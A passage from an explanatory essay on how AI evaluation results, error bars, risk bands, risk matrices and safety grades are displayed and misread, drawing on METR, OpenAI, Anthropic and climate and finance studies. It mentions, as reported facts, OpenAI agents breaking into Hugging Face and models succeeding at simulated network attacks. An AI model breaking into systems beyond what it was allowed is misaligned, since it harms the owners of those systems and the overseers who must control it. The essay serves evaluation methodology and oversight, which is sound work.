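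Most error bars on evaluation results are 95% confidence intervals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that testers could have asked. If testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's average score on the larger set.

The interval reflects two kinds of chance. Testers might have happened to pick easy questions, and a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. For a test of n questions, the variance of the score is the sum of the two:

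variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance between runs) / n

If a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across 100 questions, its expected score is 50%, and one run per question gives an interval of about 10 points either way. Under Miller's formulas, running each question four times halves the variance and narrows the interval to about 7 points. Unlimited runs would narrow it only to about 6, because the questions would still be a random sample.

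Intervals are too narrow when testers treat related questions as independent. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, where a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong. Allowing for this roughly tripled the standard error, which determines the width of the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the invented score of 62, the correct interval would be 16 to 24 points either way instead of 10.

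Many published scores have no interval. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes reporting a single accuracy figure per model as the dominant practice. He reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. After correcting for multiple comparisons across all 36 pairs of models, he found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

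### The interval around a gain

In the invented example, the old model scores 48, with an interval of 38 to 58, and the new model scores 62, with an interval of 52 to 72. Because the intervals overlap, a reader might conclude that the gain could easily be noise.

The right calculation uses the interval around the difference. If each model took a separate random set of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(0.48 × 0.52/100 + 0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 7 points. The gain is therefore 14 points, give or take slightly less than 14, so the interval just excludes zero even though the two separate intervals overlap.

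Testing two models on the same tasks usually gives a more precise comparison, because differences in task difficulty affect both scores. The precision depends on how many tasks only one of the models solves.

| How the models were tested | Solved only by the new model | Solved only by the old model | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | – | – | 0 to 28 points |
| Same tasks, unrelated results | 32 | 18 | 0 to 28 points |
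| Same tasks, similar strengths | 20 | 6 | 4 to 24 points |
| Same tasks, nothing lost | 14 | 0 | 7 to 21 points |

All four rows have the same two scores and the same error bars, so a reader cannot work out the interval for the gain from the usual display. Someone who sees only the two bars might dismiss a gain that the full results clearly support. A developer could prevent this omission effect by printing the interval for the difference. Miller recommends reporting both this interval and the correlation between the two models' results.

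### When there are only a few attempts

The usual formula does not work when a test has few attempts and the model nearly always succeeds or fails. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in all 12 attempts on the AI Security Institute's network, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if failure were impossible. An exact method gives 74% to 100%. For Kimi K3, which completed its simulated attack once in 10 attempts, the exact method gives about 0.3% to 45%.

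Confidence intervals matter most when a result is reassuring. If a model fails all 10 of its attempts at an attack, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still extends to 31%. An attacker who could retry freely would soon succeed at that rate, so "0 of 10" is much weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Displaying the interval with the result would show readers how high the success rate could be.

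These intervals show only how much results vary across repeated attempts at one attack. Twelve runs against the same network are still a sample of one network, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do against a differently designed one.

### Errors outside the interval

An interval also leaves out errors that would affect every task in the same direction. The most important one in a dangerous-capability evaluation is weak elicitation, where testers do too little to draw out the model's full ability, for example by giving it poor tools or too little time. Suppose the new model would solve 75% of the tasks with better tools but solves only 62% with the testers' basic setup. The interval of 52% to 72% excludes the better result. With 1,000 tasks, the interval would narrow to between 59% and 65%, which would make the underestimate look more certain.

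Elicitation, such as the wording of instructions, can affect a score as much as chance. GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam rose by 8.6 points when the tester improved the instructions. Outside evaluators also work under limits that error bars don't show. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it used five tasks and had access for 10 business days. An interval would be wider because there were so few tasks, but its width would not depend on how long METR had access.

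The test may also differ from the real threat. The network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into had no security team watching it, which probably made the attack easier than a real one. An undefended target makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the opposite of the error caused by weak elicitation. The two errors may not cancel out, so a report should describe both beside the interval.

### The range behind METR's dots

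A single point on a chart can leave out a lot of uncertainty, as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 shows. In late 2025 METR put the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of the interval is about 11 times the bottom, a gap equal to roughly two years of progress if horizons double every seven months. One of the original METR paper's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

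METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, or repeating the analysis on many random samples drawn from its results. It first resamples families of similar tasks, then the tasks within them, and finally the attempts at each task. The upper end for Opus 4.5 was so high mainly because the test had too few long tasks to rule out a long horizon.

The problem got worse with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, for which Cotra reported a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two models' intervals overlap heavily, but the models could still be distinguishable. Both were tested on the same tasks and tended to succeed on the same ones, so the comparison between them is more precise than the estimate of either horizon.

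In a research note on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined several errors that its intervals leave out. The table combines METR's estimates with the two omissions described above.

| Source of error | Inside METR's interval? | Likely effect on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the test | Yes | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the fitted curve | No | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
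| Errors in the human times | No | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Weak elicitation | No | Higher, by an unknown amount |
| Tasks unlike real work | No | Unknown |

The shape of the fitted curve can lower a model's time horizon even when its results improve. When METR changed the results on every task shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, which flattened the original curve. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

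A few tasks also had a large influence on the estimate. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few public tasks about AI research. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of them are expert estimates, not measurements. METR estimates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The tasks ranked as longest are probably ranked that way partly because someone overestimated their times, which would make the leading models' time horizons too long.

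The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler supports the opposite conclusion. Counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%, but adding the uncertainty in human times widened METR's intervals by only 14%. The choice between two defensible treatments of the human data therefore matters more than the extra width of the intervals.

METR found that its time horizon estimate generally stayed within the published interval when it made reasonable changes to its analysis. The interval is therefore a fair guide to the errors METR could estimate, partly because it is wide. It is less useful for judging how elicitation and realism affect the estimate, since METR's alternative analyses did not vary them.

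A summary can mention uncertainty without showing how large it is. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that the model's election integrity results were slightly lower than its predecessor's "but within the margin of error". Readers can rightly conclude from this sentence that they shouldn't make much of the decline, but they can't tell from it how large a decline the test could have missed.

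### Climate negotiators and three displays of a forecast

The best evidence on how officials read ranges comes from climate policy. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference for *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. About half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

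The policymakers first assumed that every country would keep its pledge to limit emissions, and gave probabilities for four ranges of warming by 2100: below 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C and above 4°C. They then saw a possible path for global emissions and the warming that 30 climate models predicted for it. Finally, they gave their probabilities again, this time assuming that emissions would follow that path.

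Bosetti and colleagues randomly assigned each policymaker one of three displays. The first was a box covering the central 90% of the predictions, with a line at the average. The second added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third added a dot for every model.

Most policymakers moved towards the forecast, but not very far. About 19% adopted it almost exactly, 61% moved in its direction, and 18% left all four probabilities unchanged. The researchers measured the distance between two sets of probabilities as the square root of the summed squared differences. On average, the policymakers' first answers were 0.41 from the forecast, and their second answers were 0.32 from the forecast and 0.21 from their first answers.

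Bosetti and colleagues concluded that the policymakers gave the forecast less weight than their own beliefs, but they did not publish a single figure for the weights. The distances give a rough estimate. If people took a weighted average of their beliefs and the forecast, the distance they moved would be proportional to the forecast's weight, and the distance remaining would be proportional to the weight of their own beliefs. The ratio of 0.21 to 0.32 suggests about 40% for the forecast and 60% for their own beliefs. This is only an approximation, because the two distances add up to more than the initial distance of 0.41, so people did not all move straight towards the forecast.

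To compare the displays, the researchers checked whether each second answer was closer to the forecast than the first one had been.

| Display | Effect on the chance of moving closer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Range and average | Baseline | – |
| Range, average and outlying models | −1 point | 6 points |
| Range, average and every model | +16 points | 6 points |

Showing every model had a substantial effect, though its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 28 points. The estimated effect was between 12 and 19 points in the other versions of the analysis. It was not statistically significant on the researchers' other measures, including the overall distance from the forecast. Showing every model also didn't help with warming above 4°C, the most dangerous outcome. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use the display for catastrophic AI risks.

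A reader cannot work out the individual predictions from the range, so the improvement may come from the extra information, such as where the models cluster, as well as from the dots themselves. Policymakers found the three displays about equally credible and rated the fullest one only slightly more informative.

The researchers repeated the main parts of the experiment with 113 European business students (140 elsewhere in the article) who were preparing to play negotiators in a simulation. The students began with beliefs similar to the policymakers' but moved further toward the forecast, and 25% adopted it almost exactly. With the basic display, they were about 21 percentage points more likely than the policymakers to move closer to the forecast. The choice of display had no significant effect on the students.

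Bosetti and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers should test displays on the people who will use them. But the evidence that the two groups respond differently is weaker than it first appears. The estimated difference in the effect of the full display was 16 points with a standard error of 9, so it could be due to chance. There is better evidence that policymakers held more firmly to their own beliefs.

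How far the policymakers should have moved toward the forecast is also debatable. Bosetti and colleagues consider it rational for anyone without private knowledge of the models to adopt the forecast. But climate models share assumptions and can share mistakes, so the proportion of models that predict an outcome is not necessarily its probability. The researchers suggest that negotiators may also have been reluctant to depart from their country's position, and that some policymakers may have doubted the emissions path despite the instruction to accept it.

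For AI, the closest counterpart to the full display would be a chart with a separate estimate from each evaluator or method of analysis. For Opus 4.6, the chart could show 12 hours from METR's standard method, about 7 hours from the private tasks alone, and the estimates from the other curves. Officials could then see whether a conclusion depends on one method. They would also need to know that most of these estimates reuse the same test runs, because otherwise they could mistake ten dots from one dataset for ten independent confirmations.

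### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Developers and officials may leave out intervals because they fear that readers will stop trusting the number. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. The topics included unemployment, migration and global warming.

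Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the sources fell only slightly. Most of the decline came when the text expressed uncertainty in words, for example by saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. A numerical range reduced trust little or not at all. On this evidence, "62, with a 95% interval from 52 to 72" is a safer choice than "62, though this is uncertain".

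The result should apply fairly well to the public's view of government AI tests. It is less certain to apply to company leaders, who may know the testers personally, or to intervals as wide as METR's. An interval from 5 to 66 hours could reasonably lower a reader's confidence in the estimate, and it would be a mistake to hide the interval to restore that confidence.

### What readers understand by "likely"

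Many risk reports express uncertainty only in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, defines its terms numerically. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested the IPCC's probability terms in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Members of the public took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as too low and "very unlikely" as too high. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term, people interpreted the terms more as the IPCC intended and distinguished them better. The pattern was similar across the samples.

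If officials make the same error, a statement that a model is "very unlikely" to enable a catastrophe may alarm them more than the author intended, and a warning that harm is "very likely" may alarm them less. Specialists who use defined terms every day may do better than the public, but AI reports often have no shared definitions. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 calls the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", which one reader could take to mean a 5% chance and another a one-in-a-million chance.

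Verbal labels are also too coarse to distinguish between the probabilities of rare disasters. On the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely" covers every probability below 1%, so a yearly risk of 0.9% would have the same label as one of 0.001%, which is 900 times smaller. Adding a number would solve this only if the developer had a defensible estimate. Without one, a precise figure could be more misleading than the label.

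### Choosing the convenient end of a range

A wide range may also let readers believe what they already wanted to. An official who favoured delaying Opus 4.5 could have cited the upper end of METR's interval, 20 hours, and one who opposed a delay could have cited the lower end, less than two hours. Both would have quoted the result accurately. Dieckmann and colleagues found some support for this concern in *Seeing What You Want to See*, which concludes that imprecise ranges encourage people to interpret evidence in line with their motives.

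Part of the problem is that an error bar looks the same along its whole length, although the results support some values in it more strongly than others. For the invented score of 62, they support a true score of 62 about seven times as strongly as one at either end of the interval. Shading the bar darkest in the middle would show this, as would a sentence saying that values near the centre are more plausible. A determined advocate could still quote one end of the interval selectively, but this would be easier to challenge.

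In the Paris experiment, policymakers moved towards the forecast more often when the display included every model. This gives some further reassurance that extra detail does not mainly help people to find support for their existing beliefs. If it did, the display with every model should have made them move less, because it gave them the most predictions to choose from. Drawing attention to the outlying models alone made almost no difference. The test is only indirect, because Bosetti and colleagues did not measure which outcome each policymaker wanted to be true.

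Removing the range would still leave readers with a motive to reject a score they dislike. They can call a single score imprecise, and without an interval nobody can tell whether that objection is fair.

Paying more attention to one end of a range can also be good judgment. Suppose extra safeguards are needed at a true score of 70 or more. With a measured score of 62 and no other information, there is about a 5% chance that the true score is that high. Adding the safeguards now is worthwhile if lacking them when they are needed would be more than 20 times as bad as adding them. An official who acts on the upper end for this reason is responding to the consequences of being wrong, but the reasoning would be suspect if the official switched to the lower end when the safeguards became inconvenient.

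## Thresholds, risk bands, colours and letter grades

An official deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards has to answer yes or no, however wide the interval around its score. Developers and some independent groups therefore convert results into categories, such as the two sides of a threshold, coloured bands or letter grades.

### How a score becomes a category

Converting scores to bands, colours or letter grades requires cut-points, and all scores between two neighbouring cut-points get the same label. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dashboard that gives each AI developer one of 15 grades from F− to A+, where a higher score means safer behaviour. The published grades fit 15 equal bands, each about 6.7 points wide.

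Anthropic's overall score of 73.5 is a B+, but its cyber offence score, 0.2 points lower at 73.3, is a B. OpenAI's overall score of 67.5 is also a B, although it is 5.8 points below Anthropic's cyber offence score.

Wider bands hide more about the underlying score. If scores are evenly spread and a reader guesses the middle of the band, the guess is off by a quarter of the band's width on average. That is about 1.7 points for one of the 15 letter grades and about 17 points for the "below threshold" band (0 to 69) in the invented example.

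Chance also affects which side of a threshold a model lands on when its ability is close to that threshold. A model that could solve 68% of all the tasks testers might set has about a 37% chance of scoring 70 or more on a random sample of 100. Two such models, tested on separate random samples, would land on different sides of a threshold of 70 nearly half the time.

Evenly spaced labels can stand for very uneven bands. European investment funds publish a risk indicator from 1 to 7, based mainly on volatility, which is how widely a fund's returns swing. Class 2 covers annual volatility from 0.5% to 5%, and class 6 covers 30% to 80%. Every fund in class 6 is therefore at least six times as volatile as any fund in class 2, so an investor who reads a 6 as three times as risky as a 2 would greatly underestimate the difference. A fund with 31% volatility also gets the same label as one with 79%,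 but a different label from one with 29%.

### The categories developers use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. In biology, for example, High means helping someone with basic technical training to create a known threat, and Critical includes helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

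The framework once had "low" and "medium" levels, but OpenAI removed them because they played no practical part in its safety work. It also stopped tracking persuasion, which did not fit its definition of severe harm, and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of areas for further research. A model could therefore become much more persuasive without crossing any threshold in the framework. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

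Anthropic has changed its categories as well. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* linked capability thresholds to two sets of safeguards, AI Safety Levels 2 and 3 (ASL-2 and ASL-3). A model could keep the lighter ASL-2 safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This created a buffer, so a model just short of a threshold did not automatically count as safe. Version 3.0 of the policy (2026) centres on published risk reports and covers the safety levels in an appendix. Anthropic's current categories include the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and an overall rating of misalignment risk.

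The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels. Each describes an ability in one area, such as cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, that could lead to severe harm without further safeguards. The company also sets alert thresholds below these levels so that it has some warning before a model reaches one.

The three companies' categories are not interchangeable. OpenAI uses "critical" for the higher of its two thresholds, whereas every level in Google DeepMind's framework has "critical" in its name. If an official reads that one company's model reached a critical level and another's did not, they cannot conclude from this that the first is more dangerous.

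### Results close to the line

OpenAI gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the High or Critical category. Reaching the threshold does not automatically place the model in that category. An internal advisory group weighs the test results with other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

A model's score can depend a lot on how refusals are counted. GPT-6 Astra refused many of the questions in its biology evaluations, which could make it look less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore also reported adjusted scores that count every refusal as a correct answer.

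| Test for the High level in biology | Indicative threshold | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three of the four tests as above the threshold and treated Astra as High, though only two were above it on raw scores. On the third test, Astra's raw score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, and counting its 16 refusals as correct raises that to 54. Astra would have reached the threshold if it knew the answers to at least 10 of the 16 questions it refused. This seems likely unless those questions were much harder, since it got 38 of the 44 it answered right. A card that gave only the raw score would have shown Astra below the threshold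 on this test, probably wrongly.

The threshold itself can be uncertain too. OpenAI introduced three new tests for the Critical level in biology and wrote that setting a threshold for each was difficult. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, among other evidence. On one test, predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter cells, the threshold was 0.75 and Astra's best result was 0.45. Astra would still have fallen below a slightly different threshold, but readers could not have known this from the words "below Critical".

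When assessing the cybersecurity capability of its Astra model, OpenAI used "cannot rule out" as a third answer besides yes and no. On 7 August, the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. The third answer is useful because it lets a company act before the evidence is complete, and it is more honest than giving a firm yes or no for a borderline model.

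The evidence behind the final verdict was mixed. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In the company's expert-led test, Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against hardened systems, so whether Astra qualified was a matter of judgment. Readers who see only the label cannot tell that internal and outside testers got different results on this point.

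### Why a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

A capability score covers only part of a risk, which also depends on how likely someone is to misuse the model and how much damage would follow. Organisations often combine likelihood and damage in a risk matrix, such as the one in Britain's National Risk Register. A risk matrix is a table with likelihood on one axis and damage on the other, and its cells are usually coloured from green to red.

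Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a risk matrix, a table that rates risks by likelihood and damage, can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. For example, a matrix might score likelihood and damage from 0 to 1 and rate a risk as low if both are below 0.5, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise. If the size of a risk is its likelihood multiplied by its damage, a risk with a likelihood of 0.9 and damage of 0.1 has a size of 0.09 and is rated medium, while a risk with 0.4 for both has a size of 0.16 and is rated low.

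| Risk | Likelihood | Damage | Expected damage | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |

Risk B is four times as large as risk A but has the lower rating. A matrix can be wrong about every such pair. If likelihood and damage always add up to 0.75, as they do for A and B, every medium risk is smaller than every low one. An official would then do better to toss a coin than to follow the ratings when deciding which of two risks is larger. AI incidents plausibly fit this pattern, in which worse outcomes are less likely.

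The errors arise because risks of equal size lie along a curve, while the cells have straight edges. Any cell that the curve passes through contains both larger and smaller risks. More cells make the errors smaller but don't remove them. Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

Officials could reasonably give catastrophes extra weight instead of simply multiplying likelihood by damage. This would change which pairs the matrix gets wrong, but some errors would remain unless the officials' priorities happened to follow the edges of the cells. Cox's argument is weaker when nobody can estimate likelihood or damage in numbers, as with many risks from AI, because there is then no calculated ranking to compare the matrix against. In that case the matrix records opinions, and its grid may make them look more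 exact than they are.

### Labels that made a matrix easier to read

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested what people understand from a matrix, whereas Cox's argument concerns what a matrix can represent. In their first experiment, 1,426 British adults saw information about imaginary flood risks in one of four displays: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short text. Participants answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two had its likelihood reduced more.

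The display made little difference to average scores, which ranged from 7.2 to 7.75 out of 18. Only the matrix with growing cells led to significantly higher scores than the text.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels on the scales. Each level stood for five times the value of the level before. Some participants saw the levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. A fall from level 5 to level 4 looks the same as a fall from level 2 to level 1 with the first set of labels, but with the second set these falls appear as 625 to 125 and 5 to 1.

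| Display and position of the key | Labels 1 to 5 | Labels 1 to 625 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix, separate key | 7.60 | 10.32 |
| Standard matrix, key on the axes | 7.84 | 10.86 |
| Growing cells, separate key | 7.40 | 10.10 |
| Growing cells, key on the axes | 8.36 | 11.05 |
| Text, separate key | 7.23 | 10.91 |
| Text, key in the sentences | 7.09 | 9.19 |

Overall, the labels up to 625 raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39 out of 18. The researchers had explained the fivefold steps to everyone, so the gain came from the format. Most of the gain remained when the researchers excluded questions that readers could answer directly from the new labels. The labels also helped people who saw only text, which suggests that the labels matter more than the matrix.

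Even with the 1 to 625 labels, people got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong. They also did very slightly worse than with the 1 to 5 labels on simple questions, such as reading off one risk's likelihood, perhaps because the scale was unfamiliar. More participants preferred the 1 to 5 labels (42%) than the 1 to 625 labels (35%), so a designer who relied on readers' preferences would have picked the scale that led to more wrong comparisons.

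Most participants had little experience with risk matrices. Those with experience performed comparatively well with the standard design, so officials who use one every week may gain less from a different design. The result is still a good reason to be wary of numbered levels for AI risk. If a developer's level 4 meant ten times the risk of its level 3, many readers would probably miss this even after reading the definition.

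Sutherland and colleagues note earlier concerns that coloured cells can influence judgments in unintended ways. They did not test colour themselves but call for experiments. Colour also adds the designer's opinion to the measurement, because green suggests that a risk is acceptable. An official who would tolerate less risk than the designer could mistake that opinion for part of the result.

### Average and worst-case grades

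A letter grade usually combines many results, and how it combines them can matter more than the cut-points. Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They reworded or followed up on each item in four ways, and also set the request in a realistic work situation. The dashboard can show either the average over these versions or the average of each item's lowest score.

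Worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points below the averages. The letters below apply the dashboard's bands to three of the models.

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 (A) | 73.1 (B) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 (B) | 50.3 (C) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 (B) | 35.8 (D+) |

The last two models look identical on average, but their worst-case scores differ by more than 14 points. Neither figure can be worked out from the other, so a reader who sees only the average misses information about how consistent each model is.

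Part of the fall is arithmetic. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on each of five versions of a request, and the failures are independent. Its average score is 90, but it handles all five versions safely only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so its worst-case score is 59. With 20 versions, the worst-case score would be 12. If the model instead fails on the same 10% of requests in every version, both scores are 90. A worst-case grade therefore depends on how many versions the testers wrote, so readers cannot compare it with a grade from a test that used a different number.

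Taking the lowest score also magnifies mistakes by the testers. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of rewritten requests still tested the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation. One faulty version can lower an item's worst-case score even if the model handled the other four well.

An official concerned about biological weapons should look first at the worst-case result, because a determined attacker can keep rephrasing a request until something works. OpenAI used the same logic in one of its tests of Astra, where the model succeeded only if it avoided unsafe help in all of a set number of attacks. The average result is a better guide to how the model treats ordinary users.

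The grades also depend on what the designers count as risk. By default, they mainly reflect how a model behaves, including whether it refuses dangerous requests. Anthropic has an A− for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The dashboard also shows results from a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, but these don't count towards the grade. More correct answers lower the score on this test, and all nine developers have an F or F−. An official could easily take Anthropic's A− to mean that its models contain little knowledge about such weapons, when it mostly reflects their refusal to help.

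A slider lets users include capability in the score. If s is the safety score, c is a general measure of capability and w is the weight on capability, the combined score is s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w. Suppose a strong model scores 90 for safety and 65 for capability, and a weaker one scores 65 and 30. With no weight on capability, the strong model gets an A and the weaker one gets a B−. With a weight of one half, their combined scores are 56 and 67, so the strong model drops to a C+ and the weaker one rises to a B. Both rankings are valid, because asking which model behaves better is different from asking which could do more damage.

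### What 21 users said they understood

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard freely and then rate 13 statements from 1 (lowest) to 5. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that they understood what the score represents, but only 10 gave those ratings to the statement that they understood what it does not represent. Twelve agreed that the dashboard made clear that one overall score is not enough to call an organisation safe.

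The 21 participants were a convenience sample, recruited because they were easy to reach. Even if they had been a random sample of users, the share of all users who would claim to understand the score's limits could be anywhere from 26% to 70%. The contrast between the two statements is more reliable because the same people rated both. At least 10 claimed to understand the score but not its limits, and at most one claimed the reverse. If users were equally likely to claim either kind of understanding, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

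The survey cannot show that the 20 were right. Someone who took the A− above to mean that a model lacks dangerous knowledge might sincerely report understanding the score. The 10 who were confident about its limits could also be mistaken, and some of those who admitted doubt may have understood the most. A short quiz would have separated those who understood the score from those who only thought they did, as the marked questions did in the risk matrix experiments. The survey had no comparison group that saw scores without letters, so the doubts may have had nothing to do with the grades.

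### What bands are good for

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI describes High and Critical as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments". Tying bands to commitments is a strong defence of using them. If a company agrees on a threshold of 70 and its consequences before the test, it has already decided how to treat a model that scores 71, even if someone who wants to release the model argues that it is barely over. When the only decision is whether to add a fixed set of safeguards, a reader needs to know which side of the threshold the model is on, but not its score.

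Astra provides some evidence that a band can lead to costly action. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability and announced this the next day. It also tightened security and monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. But OpenAI had already paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it might have taken many of these steps without the band.

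OpenAI had also settled less of the action in advance than the defence implies. The 2025 framework required staff to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, without defining what those would be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, pointed out the gap. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still planning the revision 11 days after its warning about Astra.

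Two models rated High under OpenAI's framework could have different safeguards, because the framework allows the company to relax them if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. An official who sees a High rating would therefore still need to check which safeguards apply.

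The case for a band is much weaker when no action depends on it. OpenAI accepted this when it dropped "low" and "medium". A rating such as Anthropic's "low" for catastrophic risk is likewise worth having only if the company explains what it would do differently at the next level up. Without that explanation, the reader gets less detail and no commitment to act.

Officials also face decisions that the developer's threshold was not designed for, such as when to strengthen hospital networks or how soon to draft a law. For these, they need to know how far the model is from the threshold and how fast that distance is shrinking. Printing the score and the threshold beside the band would show the distance and take almost no effort. It would also reopen the argument about results barely over the threshold, but OpenAI's process already leaves room for judgment, and outsiders can check that judgment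 only if they see the numbers.

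## When the developer chooses the display: evidence from financial disclosure

An AI developer usually knows more about its model than any outside reader, and it decides whether to show that reader a score, a range or only a band. Similarly, publicly traded companies know their own debts and contracts better than investors do, and they write the annual reports that investors rely on. Accounting researchers have spent decades studying how companies use their freedom in writing these reports.

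Economic theory gives one reason to expect little harm. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) showed that sceptical readers can push companies into revealing bad news. Suppose companies' risk scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst, and investors assume that a company that publishes nothing has an average score of 50. Every company below 50 then gains by publishing. Investors can now infer that the silent companies score between 50 and 100, or 75 on average, so companies below 75 publish too. This continues until only the very worst companies stay silent.

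By the same reasoning, an official who sees only a flattering relative change should assume the worst about the absolute level. But this holds only if readers think this way and companies withhold information only when it is bad. In laboratory games, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that readers were not sceptical enough about information that senders withheld. AI developers may also withhold information because details of their tests could help competitors or attackers.

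### One market risk in three formats

In the early 1990s several American companies lost large sums, sometimes unexpectedly, when interest rates, currencies or commodity prices moved. Many of them held derivatives, contracts whose value depends on such prices. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, reviewed about 500 annual reports and found significant gaps in what companies told investors about these risks.

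The SEC's *Disclosure of Accounting Policies for Derivative Financial Instruments and Derivative Commodity Instruments* (1997) introduced Item 305 of Regulation S-K. The rule requires companies to report their market risk (the risk of loss from changes in market rates and prices) in numbers as well as words, but lets them choose the format.

To see how the formats differ, suppose an American company holds €100 million in fixed-term deposits when a euro is worth $1.10. Assume that monthly changes in the exchange rate are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.5%.

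| Format | What it contains | The invented company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Current values and contract terms, grouped by expected maturity date | €40 million due next year and €60 million the year after, worth $110 million today |
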